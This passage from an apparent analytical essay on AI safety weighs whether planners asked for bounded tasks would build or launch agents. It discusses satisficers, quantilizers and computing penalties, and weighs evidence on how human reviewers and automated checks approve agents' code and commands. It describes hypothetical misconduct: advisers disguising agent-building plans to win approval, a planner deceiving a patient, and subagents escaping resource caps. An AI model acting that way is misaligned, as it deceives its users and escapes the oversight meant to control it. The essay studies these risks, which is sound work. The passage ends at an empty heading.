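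He also reports a well-known counterexample from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in about 1990. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but a system could pursue it by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery, because "best possible" sets no limit on the resources it can use. The system would have much less reason to build anything if its goal were to win one particular game, on a given laptop, within two hours.

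Drexler's argument depends on tasks having limits on time and resources as well as on subject, and people often leave those limits out. For example, the builder in Veedrac's story asks for lots of paperclips by tomorrow, which sets a deadline but no budget or upper limit on the number of paperclips.

Drexler maintains that stronger optimisation tightens the constraints on a system's behaviour for any bounded task, though many people assume it loosens them. If developers give heavy weight to the cost of computing when they train and select a system, optimisation removes whatever does not help with the task, including modelling and planning about other matters. Developers can set this weight above the market price of computing to shape the system. Devising a perverse scheme also takes computing, so an efficient system may be unable to devise one.

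Veedrac, by contrast, treats strong optimisation as the source of the danger. But Veedrac imagines a search for plans that yield paperclips, while Drexler imagines developers selecting systems for good results at low cost. Drexler concludes that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but none that both use a lot of resources and are irrelevant to its objectives. This doesn't rule out building an agent, which can take few resources and can be relevant to the objectives. Where a scaffold is already installed, pressure for efficiency may even favour launching it, because handing over the work saves the planner's own computing.

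The leading models of 2026 also face less of this pressure than Drexler's specialised systems would. Their developers spread the cost of broad abilities over all users, so a model's knowledge of how to launch agents adds almost nothing to the price of a paperclip request. Users still pay for each token, which discourages long off-task reasoning. Drexler partly anticipated this when he observed that a good translator needs wide knowledge, including of sport, chemistry and human motives, but still only turns one piece of text into another. A planner that may return any program lacks the narrow output that makes the translator safe.

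### Goals about part of the world

A goal can also concern only a small part of the world. A chess program searches only legal moves and still plays far better than any person. The theory of utility maximisation does not require a utility function, which scores each possibility, to cover the whole world. The function can even score actions instead of results.

Suppose system A trades shares purely for profit. A second system could have this utility function:

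- if A's choice is legal, U = 1 for copying it and 0 for anything else;
- if A's choice is illegal, U = 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else.

The second system maximises its utility as strictly as A does, but extra money or power adds nothing to its score. If most of A's profits come from legal trades, the second system earns nearly as much as A.

Such a system takes more work to make. Its developers have to train A before they can train the copy, and A may do harm in the meantime. Someone also has to judge whether each action is legal, which takes far longer than reading off the day's profit. If A would launch an agent and no rule forbids it, the copy will too. To forbid it, the developers have to define which actions count as launching an agent. Armstrong could find no satisfactory definition of a subagent that would play the role of chess's complete list of legal moves.

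Companies still have commercial reasons to prefer agents of this kind. A business does not want software that might gamble with its accounts, however good the expected return. Those reasons weaken as people give AI systems broader authority and find it harder to judge individual actions.

### The computing-limit loophole

Armstrong's capped AI, which uses its few permitted cycles to make an uncapped subagent, shows how a penalty on computing can also fail. Suppose a planner loses one point for every unit of computing it uses. Doing the job directly takes 1,000 units. Launching an agent takes 5 units, and the agent then uses 10,000. If the penalty counts only the planner's own computing, delegating scores 995 points higher than doing the job directly. If it counts all the computing the plan sets in motion, delegating scores 9,005 points lower.

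The score should count everything the agent uses. A hosting company's bill does this automatically when the agent runs on the planner's account, but not when the agent finds free computing, steals it or earns the money to buy it. A deadline has a similar gap, because a goal about tomorrow gives the planner no reason to account for what the agent does after that.

Drexler's version of the score is broader because it also penalizes unintended effects that matter to people. He refers there to Armstrong's later work on *reduced impact*, a family of designs that discourage an AI from having much influence on the world. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong considers such designs a partial answer. They limit what subagents can do, because any influence the AI has through a subagent counts as its own, and this works without a definition of a subagent. But they don't prevent the AI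 from creating subagents or make it destroy them.

The version that Armstrong found most promising gives an AI the aim of making itself undetectable in the future. It would then have a reason to erase all traces of its existence, presumably including any subagents. He worried that the definition of influence might have loopholes that any remaining subagents could exploit. Both the sceptic and the pessimist think that a planner penalised for all the consequences of its plans would rarely build a powerful agent for a small job, but they disagree about whether anyone can specify all those consequences.

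### Stopping at a good enough plan

Even a planner whose scoring favours using an agent may never find a plan that does so. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *satisficing*, or settling for an option that meets a set standard. He used it to describe how creatures with limited knowledge and ability to calculate make choices. A woman who asks her neighbours one by one to water her tomatoes, and stops when somebody agrees, is satisficing.

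Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* makes a similar point about software. To build a route planner, he would begin with a standard method called A* (pronounced "A star"). It repeatedly extends whichever partial route has the lowest value of

g + h,

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h is never too high, the method finds the cheapest route. When it is too slow, programmers can use weighted A*, which ranks routes by g + w·h with w greater than 1. This drives the search towards the destination sooner, and the resulting route costs at most w times as much as the cheapest. If w is 1.5 and the best route takes 60 minutes, the planner returns one that takes no more than 90. Many routes may meet that limit, and the details of the algorithm determine which of them the driver sees.

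Yudkowsky expected the same of a general AI. Its answers would be good but not optimal, and they would reflect what it can easily invent as well as what its goal rewards.

Whether a planner proposes agents then depends partly on which plans come up early in its search. Suppose a planner thinks of plans one at a time, at random, and returns the first that has at least a 95% chance of success. If a fraction s of the plans it thinks of are direct plans that pass, and a fraction t are agent-building plans that pass, it returns an agent-building plan with probability

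t / (s + t).

With s at 20% and t at 0.1%, this comes to about 0.5%, even if the agent-building plans are the best of all.

If the user raises the standard to 98%, the online order no longer passes, because its chance of success is 97%. If no other direct plan passes either, s falls to zero and the planner keeps searching until it finds a plan that uses an agent. Satisficing therefore protects against agents only while some direct plan can meet the standard. Veedrac's builder raises the standard by asking for a better way.

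### Whether a satisficer will build a maximiser

Armstrong argues that satisficing offers little protection in any case. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, he compares a world that contains an agent maximising the utility U with one that contains an agent satisficing it:

E(U, given a maximiser) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer),

where E is the expected value. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its standard therefore has an alternative, which is to turn itself into a maximiser and leave the strategy to that. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier option. Armstrong concluded that, without a very well-designed ban on this move, people should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

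The argument shows that a satisficer can build a maximiser, but several commenters denied that it will. A maximiser may do better, but a satisficer has no interest in doing better once an option meets its standard. If placing the online order and building a maximiser both meet the standard, the goal favours neither. One commenter complained that a satisficer is not well defined until somebody specifies how it chooses between acceptable options.

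Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser is enough to meet the standard, whereas remaining a satisficer might not be, since a satisficer content to stay as it was would never get anything done. This is a fair point about a satisficer with no adequate plan, but it has little force when the planner has already found a supplier with paperclips in stock.

The strongest example for Armstrong came from a commenter called BruceyB. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her standard. Her expectation is therefore

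½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which falls short. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and take the ten, which gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. To reach her standard, she has to rewrite herself.

Armstrong added the example to his post. But Sally doesn't need a maximiser to get the nine paperclips, because a simple controller with a rule to refuse the first prize would get her just as many. Other commenters pointed out that Sally would not need to change at all if she chose a whole strategy in advance and kept to it. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. One of the commenters replied that it would still use its ordinary tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies met the standard.

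Much also depends on how a satisficer is defined. Armstrong's satisficer judges a plan by the average number of paperclips it would produce, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. Another version counts paperclips only up to nine. To that satisficer, a 90% chance of an enormous number is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and a certain 20 is worth the full nine, so it chooses the 20. It avoids wild gambles, but it still maximises, though its score is capped, and it may go on counting its paperclips to make sure it has nine.

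Another comment said that a simple and effective way to meet a standard is often to build a maximising "minion" that gathers resources, which is an agent-building plan in the strict sense. The satisficer does not change, but the minion may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. The dispute is over how often this is the simplest way. That seems unlikely for paperclips and more plausible for a standard that no known direct plan can meet. Someone else argued that a satisficer might avoid grand schemes, because trying to take over the world provokes opposition and modest demands are more likely to succeed.

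### Satisficers and power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that an unambitious system will avoid power. They define a satisficer as one that picks uniformly at random from the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player turns left, a ghost kills him at once. If he turns right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals. A maximiser survives under four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require survival. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives under the two goals that give death a utility of 0, and survives half the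 time under the other four.

Averaged over the six goals, the maximiser, the satisficer and a player that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random all survive in two thirds of cases, which is the share of outcomes that require survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Roughly, if staying alive or gaining power makes available n times as many outcomes of the same kind, then at least n times as many ways of shuffling the utilities lead the rule to favour those outcomes as lead it to favour the alternative. This is true even of a system that tries to get the *worst* outcome.

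The theorem describes tendencies across many goals and does not predict what a planner will do with a particular one. The shuffling gives the goal of being eaten by the ghost the same weight as the goal of reaching the cherry. Somebody who asks for paperclips has already chosen a goal, and a box of paperclips can arrive tomorrow whether or not anyone builds an agent. The theorem would support agent-building plans for tasks in which most acceptable outcomes can be reached only after an agent is built. Founding a billion-dollar company might be such a task.

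Turner and Tadepalli list exceptions, including AI that shares human interests and systems that designers cannot redirect from one outcome to another. They also suggest why the tendency might become stronger as AI improves. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm never leaves the first room, whatever its reward, so nobody can redirect it to a goal elsewhere. Algorithms that explore better can pursue goals throughout the level, and they leave the room for most of those goals. Thorstad examines an earlier theorem in the same line of work and concludes that it does not show that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

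Sceptics cannot rely on satisficing to favour ordinary plans over strange ones. A satisficer that picks evenly among all adequate programs gives no extra weight to the kind that people would write.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design, the *quantilizer*, that does have such a preference. It starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those people might make, weighted by how likely people are to make them. It then ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

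MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, presents quantilizing as a way to make satisficing precise and as an answer to the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will probably not do it, even when it would score best.

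The protection comes from simple arithmetic. Choosing from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so for any group of plans

P(quantilizer picks one of them) ≤ (their share of the trusted distribution) / q.

If agent-building plans make up 1 in 10,000 of the trusted distribution, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% picks one at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of the time. It reaches that limit only if every agent-building plan ranks in the top 1%. Taylor's bound on harm follows from the same reasoning. No plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as high. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee does better.

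The limit depends heavily on both numbers:

| Planner picks from | Agent-building plans are 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | at most 0.1% | at most 1% | at most 10% |
| Top 1% | at most 1% | at most 10% | no limit |
| Top 0.1% | at most 10% | no limit | no limit |

A user who wants better plans has to choose a smaller fraction, which weakens the guarantee. Repeated use also weakens it. At 1% per request, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent requests leads to an agent can reach 63%.

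Rejecting dull answers has the same effect as moving to the right in the table. Suppose only 1% of the plans in the trusted distribution would deliver any paperclips, and all the agent-building plans are among them. If the user discards the rest, agent-building plans make up 1 in 100 of what remains, and choosing from the top 1% of that gives no protection. The range of plans that people would find worth using therefore has to be safe.

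MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave badly in repeated games. A related weakness affects plans made one step at a time. If a planner draws each of ten steps from the top 10% of ordinary steps, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be under ordinary behavior. For example, programmers ordinarily open accounts, write loops and call models, but together these steps make an agent. The bound protects against strange plans built from ordinary steps only if the planner quantilizes over whole plans.

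The figure of 1 in 10,000 may also be out of date for plans that launch an existing agent. Few human plans for getting paperclips would have involved an AI agent in 2015, but by 2026 many programmers launch one several times a day. If 5% of human plans for a task involve launching an agent, a quantilizer with those plans as its trusted distribution may choose such a plan every time. It would still rarely train a new general AI, because people hardly ever plan to do that for an errand. Quantilizers therefore protect more against creating unfamiliar agents than against launching familiar ones, which is roughly what a sensible user would want.

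Someone can easily run a rough quantilizer by sampling 100 plans from a model whose output they trust and keeping the one that scores best. If one in 10,000 of the model's plans involves building an agent, the chance that the sample contains such a plan is only 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%. The hard part is finding a model to trust. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a quantilizer which starts from a uniform distribution over options shows the same tendency towards power as a maximiser, so the safety has to come from the choice of distribution.

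In an exchange in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, an advocate of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem. The advocate preferred to give an AI goals with diminishing returns, so that each gain is worth less to it than the last. Such an AI can still maximise expected utility, but it favours a safe, modest result over a gamble on a vast one. For a bounded task, this resembles a goal that takes effort and resources into account, because beyond some point more success is not worth the extra effort and resources.

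### Plans drawn at random

If the safety of a planner depends on where its plans come from, the worst source would be the set of all possible plans. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger, describes picking a plan at random from everything anyone could write in a formal language, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run a fast simulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

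He gives several reasons. The goal is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that could also be used for many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. This endangers people, who depend on resources the plan could use and could build a rival AI. On this view, the danger comes from the task itself, not from anything mysterious about agents or self-awareness. The argument doesn't have to assume that plans are malicious, only that most plans that succeed at such a goal have these features.

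The argument concerns extremely ambitious goals, and this part of it does not cover building an agent, so it doesn't directly support the claim about paperclips. For a bounded task, it may even count against that claim. If shorter plans get more weight, as is presumably intended, then most of the weight among plans that deliver paperclips goes to short programs that do little else. Taking control of a country's steel supply takes far more instructions than placing an order, and the extra instructions add almost nothing to the chance of having paperclips tomorrow.

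However, whether a plan is short depends on the available tools, as it did for the robot facing the guard. Under a standard weighting, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. On a computer with an assistant installed, the shortest program may be "ask the assistant to get paperclips". A random plan would then often launch an agent, but only one that already existed.

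Developers train real planners first on huge quantities of human writing, so these planners do not draw from all possible programs. A model trained to continue human text will tend to propose what people would propose, which for paperclips means a shop. Bensinger anticipates this reply and accepts that today's models may never become capable of the ambitious goals he has in mind. If they do, he argues, training on human data will not have made them "humans plus noise". In his view, a system can model people without being like a person, just as a weather model is not like a cloud, and most systems that imitate people well would be alien inside.

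Bensinger may be right about the process inside the model, but on a bounded task people mostly see its output. If a model accurately predicts what people would write in answer to a request for paperclips, its plans will be human-like even if the process that produced them is strange. Bensinger's reply becomes stronger as the task moves away from anything people have done. There are countless human examples of ordering stationery but none of simulating a brain, so a model that managed to simulate one would have to go beyond its examples, and we could learn little from human writing about how it did so.

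Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which shifts their plans from what people would do towards what works. This training can instil habits without producing a system that checks whether each possible action raises the chance of success. A programming model may understand that seizing a data centre would help it finish a piece of software, and still simply write the software without seizing one, because training has shaped it to write software. Human experts also tend to act on trained judgement and rarely work out every decision from its consequences. Pessimists answer that somebody can always build a system that searches harder, and that habits fail where competition is fierce or the problem is new, though neither condition describes a paperclip order very well.

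### What models propose

Thorstad ran a small experiment based on a famous example by Stuart Russell. In the example, a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and it listed a range of sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, its answer was no, because the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives and relieve suffering.

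He takes this as a sign that a language model can recognise the unstated limits of a badly worded request. Russell's example does seem to need a system that takes instructions far more literally than a person would. But Thorstad's experiment is one informal conversation with a model that was already old when his paper appeared. Asking a model whether it would carry out an atrocity also tests what it knows more than how it behaves when carrying out a task. The list of strategies is better evidence, since producing such a list is all an advisory planner does.

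One harmless answer is very little evidence about rare harmful ones. To be 95% confident that a planner proposes building an agent in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, a tester would need about 30,000 answers with no such proposal. The requests would have to resemble real errands, and the planner would have to be free to return any program. The tester should also record whether each proposal launches an existing agent or creates a new one, and whether a direct plan would have done better. Without these records, a high count could mean that agents were the right choice, or only that the model favored clever answers.

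The clearest cases so far of models taking such steps, Claude's rewritten scaffold and the coordinating agent in Numina Fuse, come from demanding work, not errands. But they show that launching agents is now a normal thing for a capable model to do, so it would not be extremely unlikely under a trusted distribution built from such models' answers.

A test on errands should also include users who reject the first answer, as Veedrac's builder does. A planner might answer 30,000 first requests with ordinary advice but behave quite differently when each user replies, "Is there a better way?"

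## People who check plans before carrying them out

Even if a planner proposes building an agent, somebody has to launch it, and that person may refuse. Sceptics who make this argument draw on the "tool" AI proposal that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made in 2011 and 2012.

### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky worked out the idea in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a version of Karnofsky's Google Maps-like planner that takes about ten lines of code, with the last line reporting the best-scoring action. A user who dislikes the answer can add a constraint and run the planner again, as a driver can insist on a certain road.

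*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his 2012 critique of the organisation now called MIRI, gives the general version. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes A. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of A and other actions that score well. Programmers can replace the execution with a report wherever the two steps can be separated, and Karnofsky thought they could be in nearly all modern software. He saw no reason for such a tool to trick anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise P.

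He also expected people to be prudent, writing that conventional wisdom holds it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world until people are very sure that it will do its job helpfully. The objection to agent-building plans is therefore that someone who asks for paperclips and reads "run this autonomous program" will choose another option, like the user who declines to run the script in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*.

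Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a "trivial" master program, which would repeatedly query the tool for the next action and carry it out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work. But Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless the owner connects the two, which he considered "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He worried more about greedy or malicious users than careless ones.

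A scaffold is almost the master program that Tallinn described, and by 2026 connecting one is easy and tempting. Karnofsky had allowed for some movement in this direction. He suggested that if a tool needed more data, programmers could gradually let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

### Review as a filter

Suppose a fraction a of a planner's proposals build agents. Reviewers accept a fraction r₁ of those and a fraction r₂ of the rest. Among the plans that people carry out, the share that build agents is

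a·r₁ / (a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂).

If 5% of proposed plans involve building an agent, and reviewers accept 10% of those and 80% of the others, then about 0.65% of the accepted plans (0.005/0.765) involve building an agent. If reviewers accept 80% of both kinds, the share stays at 5%.

Review multiplies the odds that a plan builds an agent by r₁/r₂, which here lowers them from 1:19 to 1:152. Being stricter with all plans equally doesn't change the share that build agents. A reviewer who rejects nine in ten proposals regardless of content launches fewer agents in total, but agents still make up 5% of what she approves. The share also rises if the planner proposes agents much more often and the reviewers' approval rates stay the same. If half of all proposals build agents, the share rises to 11% with the same reviewers who achieved 0.65%.

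Reviewers also have to recognise an agent-building plan before they can treat it differently. If they recognise only half of these plans and accept the rest at the usual 80% rate, r₁ rises from 10% to 45% and the share rises to 2.9%. So the objection holds only if reviewers can tell what a plan would do and are willing to reject it. The early replies to Karnofsky mostly concern reviewers' ability to tell, while the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns both their ability and their willingness.

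### Plans that a reviewer cannot follow

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* points out that the step of reporting the best action hides a hard problem. The chess computer Deep Blue can tell a player that he will lose unless he moves a pawn, but the full explanation is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. A planner might similarly offer a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and the user would have to take it on faith because no human can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

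Yudkowsky thinks that rewarding the planner for plans that people understand creates new faults. He borrows an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that there is none, that the patient will certainly die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The explanation is clear, and the plan succeeds by the planner's standard. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate explanations, the planner may earn more reward by telling the patient something false. Yudkowsky objects that somebody still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a specification. He does not claim that any one of these failures is certain.

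In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong raises a related worry about summaries. He expects an efficient plan to consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, or just a list of commands to type. People won't be able to see the plan's purpose in its steps, so in practice they will judge the planner's summary. Training the planner to summarise toy problems well doesn't guarantee an honest summary of a plan that would change the world. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) applies this to agent-building. Armstrong argues that the planner is one of its owner's best resources, so "turn me into an agent" will often be the best plan. The plan need not include this as an explicit step, because the conversion could be a side effect of something complicated, or people might consult the tool so often that they end up carrying out its decisions.

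Several commenters objected that Armstrong was assuming an opaque machine. They said that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and that simpler AI systems could help monitor the more complex ones. Others answered that all but a few basic methods of machine learning were already hard to interpret. Both sides were partly right, because the inner workings of the models of 2026 are opaque, but much of what they propose is ordinary prose and code that a patient reader can follow.

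These arguments matter less for simple tasks, such as getting paperclips, than for hard ones, such as curing cancer. A reviewer can refuse a plan without understanding it, and someone who refuses an opaque plan for getting paperclips can still order a box online. But refusing every opaque plan for curing cancer would defeat the purpose of asking for one. People can sometimes test a result without following the reasoning behind it, as when a laboratory tests a protein or a proof checker verifies a proof. Testing works less well on a program that launches an agent, because the agent's behavior will depend on the situations it encounters.

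### Advice that does not aim at acceptance

Drexler accepts that an adviser rewarded for results has a reason to manipulate its client, since advice achieves nothing until somebody takes it. He proposes that developers instead optimise advice for the results it would have *if the client accepted it*. Those expected results don't depend on how likely the client is to accept, so the adviser gains nothing by persuading them.

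Suppose an agent-building plan is worth $100 if the client carries it out, and a direct plan is worth $97. The client would accept the direct plan 80% of the time. She would accept the agent-building plan 10% of the time if the adviser described it frankly, and 80% of the time if it called the agent "a small helper program".

| Proposal | Expected value, counting refusals as zero | Value if accepted |
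|---|---|---|
| Direct plan | $77.60 | $97 |
| Agent-building plan, described frankly | $10 | $100 |
| Agent-building plan, disguised | $80 | $100 |

An adviser optimised for results will disguise a plan if it can, because a proposal that the client will probably refuse is nearly worthless. It proposes the plan openly only if it cannot disguise it. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued in favour of review that a planner that anticipates refusals will not suggest killing everyone, since nobody would accept that plan. Armstrong concluded instead that such a planner will look for plans that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late.

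Drexler's adviser scores the agent-building plan at $100 whether the plan is described frankly or disguised. It has no incentive to lie or to avoid proposals that clients dislike, so it will recommend the agent whenever the agent is even slightly better. His design makes the reviewer's information more trustworthy but leaves it entirely to her to reject plans. Because the adviser scores the two descriptions equally, a separate accuracy requirement has to determine which one the client reads.

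Drexler would have the adviser offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose. This partly answers Yudkowsky's demand for a specification, since "value if accepted" is a definite quantity, but defining it doesn't ensure that training produces an adviser that pursues it. Drexler also concedes that if developers succeed by attracting users, the systems that win may be those whose advice is most appealing rather than most valuable, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

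### What it costs to ask

Yudkowsky's remaining reply is that most software acts without human advice, because the advice usually isn't worth the effort of getting it. He thought Karnofsky had overlooked this because people notice the small part of software that interacts with them. Programmers involve a human mainly for what the machine can't yet do. With some theorem provers of the time, for instance, a person suggested a route to the proof and the program followed it.

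Drexler gives more weight to what human advice contributes. An engineer who reviews a proposed design learns what she wants as well as looking for dangers, so her review is part of the work. He expects machines to take over fast "tactical" decisions, such as steering a missile, while people keep the "strategic" ones, where there is time to think and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make excellent decisions can just as well offer people several excellent options. For decisions in between, he suggests that a system should predict when a person would be concerned, and ask them when it cannot tell whether they would approve.

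The disagreement is about quantities. Suppose a check costs k, the proposed action is harmful with probability q, the reviewer catches a fraction c of harmful actions, and the harm would cost L. Asking is worthwhile when

q·c·L > k.

If a check takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, it costs $0.50. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the check is worth making when the harm from such an action would exceed about $5,600. If the reviewer catches only 14%, the harm would have to exceed about $36,000. Poor reviewing therefore makes people less willing to be asked, with good reason. Researchers have now measured how good reviewers are.

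### How people treat code written by AI

Much of the evidence concerns *pull requests*, proposed changes to a shared program that its maintainers can merge or close. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and had left the rest open. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the total, and maintainers merged 82.6% of its changes, usually deciding in under an hour. The merge rate was 53.8% for Cognition's Devin and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot. Without Codex, the overall rate drops to about 51%. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts the same changes by task and finds that maintainers merged 84% of changes to documentation but only 55% of those meant to make a program run faster.

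A fair comparison of agents' work with human work has to allow for differences between projects. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests to files that configure cloud computing. The stakes are higher than in most programming because a change to these files can open a route into a network or grant someone access. Some agents worked under a developer's name and left traces only in the record of changes. Maintainers merged 87.4% of these agents' requests and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same project, however, they merged the agents' requests 4 percentage points less often than human ones, so these agents must have been most active in projects that accept most changes anyway. When the agent's role was disclosed, maintainers merged its requests 8.4 points less often than human requests for the same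 type of change in the same project.

The rate for AI-written changes is 8.4 points below the human rate of 78.9%, which, taken at face value, makes r₁/r₂ about 0.9. The sceptic's example requires a ratio of 0.125. Maintainers are somewhat more suspicious of AI-written changes, but not nearly enough to filter them out. The comparison is loose because most of these changes do not create agents, and maintainers can test a merged change and undo it later.

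Approval is also not always a human judgement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes meant to improve performance that people and agents submitted to the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's, and approved changes from both groups were merged at the same rate. In one project, crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent-written pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account that said a crew of AI agents had done the review. On 162 of those 220, it was the only third-party comment.

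When maintainers do reject a pull request, they rarely cite autonomy as the reason. According to the studies that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises, most rejections happen because reviewers abandon the request, someone has already made the same change, or the code fails its tests. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes dominated the outcome for both people and agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that acceptance of agents' work grew partly because developers got used to its style.

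### Permission prompts

Coding agents offer a closer test of Karnofsky's reviewer, because many of them wait for the user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. But many users also let commands run without review. By June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version had set a standing rule that allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

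To test whether the remaining reviewers notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *auto mode*, in which a separate automated check reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%.

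The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Its figures from real use show a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

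By the filter formula, such reviewing achieves little. If agent-building plans got past people as often as the dangerous command did, 86.4% of the time, and everything else passed at the usual 97%, plans that made up 5% of proposals would make up 4.5% of what people carried out. With the automated check, the share would be 0.6%, assuming the check also passes 97% of ordinary actions. That is almost exactly what the sceptic hoped to get from human reviewers. But auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Launching an agent would not in itself be grounds for blocking a plan, and everyone who sees a Claude Code prompt has already launched an agent.

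One of Anthropic's figures supports the sceptics, since it shows that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. This fits Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions, and a plan is what Karnofsky's reviewer was supposed to read. Many of these rejections may be requests for a better plan, like the one from Veedrac's builder, rather than refusals on safety grounds. Still, people clearly pay more attention to a single plan than to the two-hundredth command they are asked to approve.

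For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking everything "defeats the point of being faster", because a prompt appeared every ten seconds. The participants were volunteers recruited through professional networks and social media, and they were describing their own habits. The experiment with planted commands suggests that they overstated how carefully they check.

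Writing rules in advance does not obviously help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or left the decision to an automated reviewer. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for most types of action, so they still had to decide while they were busy, and a person explicitly approved most of the overreach.

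Approval prompts sometimes give even a careful reader too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains, which could easily be a script that queries a model and runs the replies. Because the reports cover only incidents, they cannot show how often a careless approval causes no harm.

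### What people still refuse

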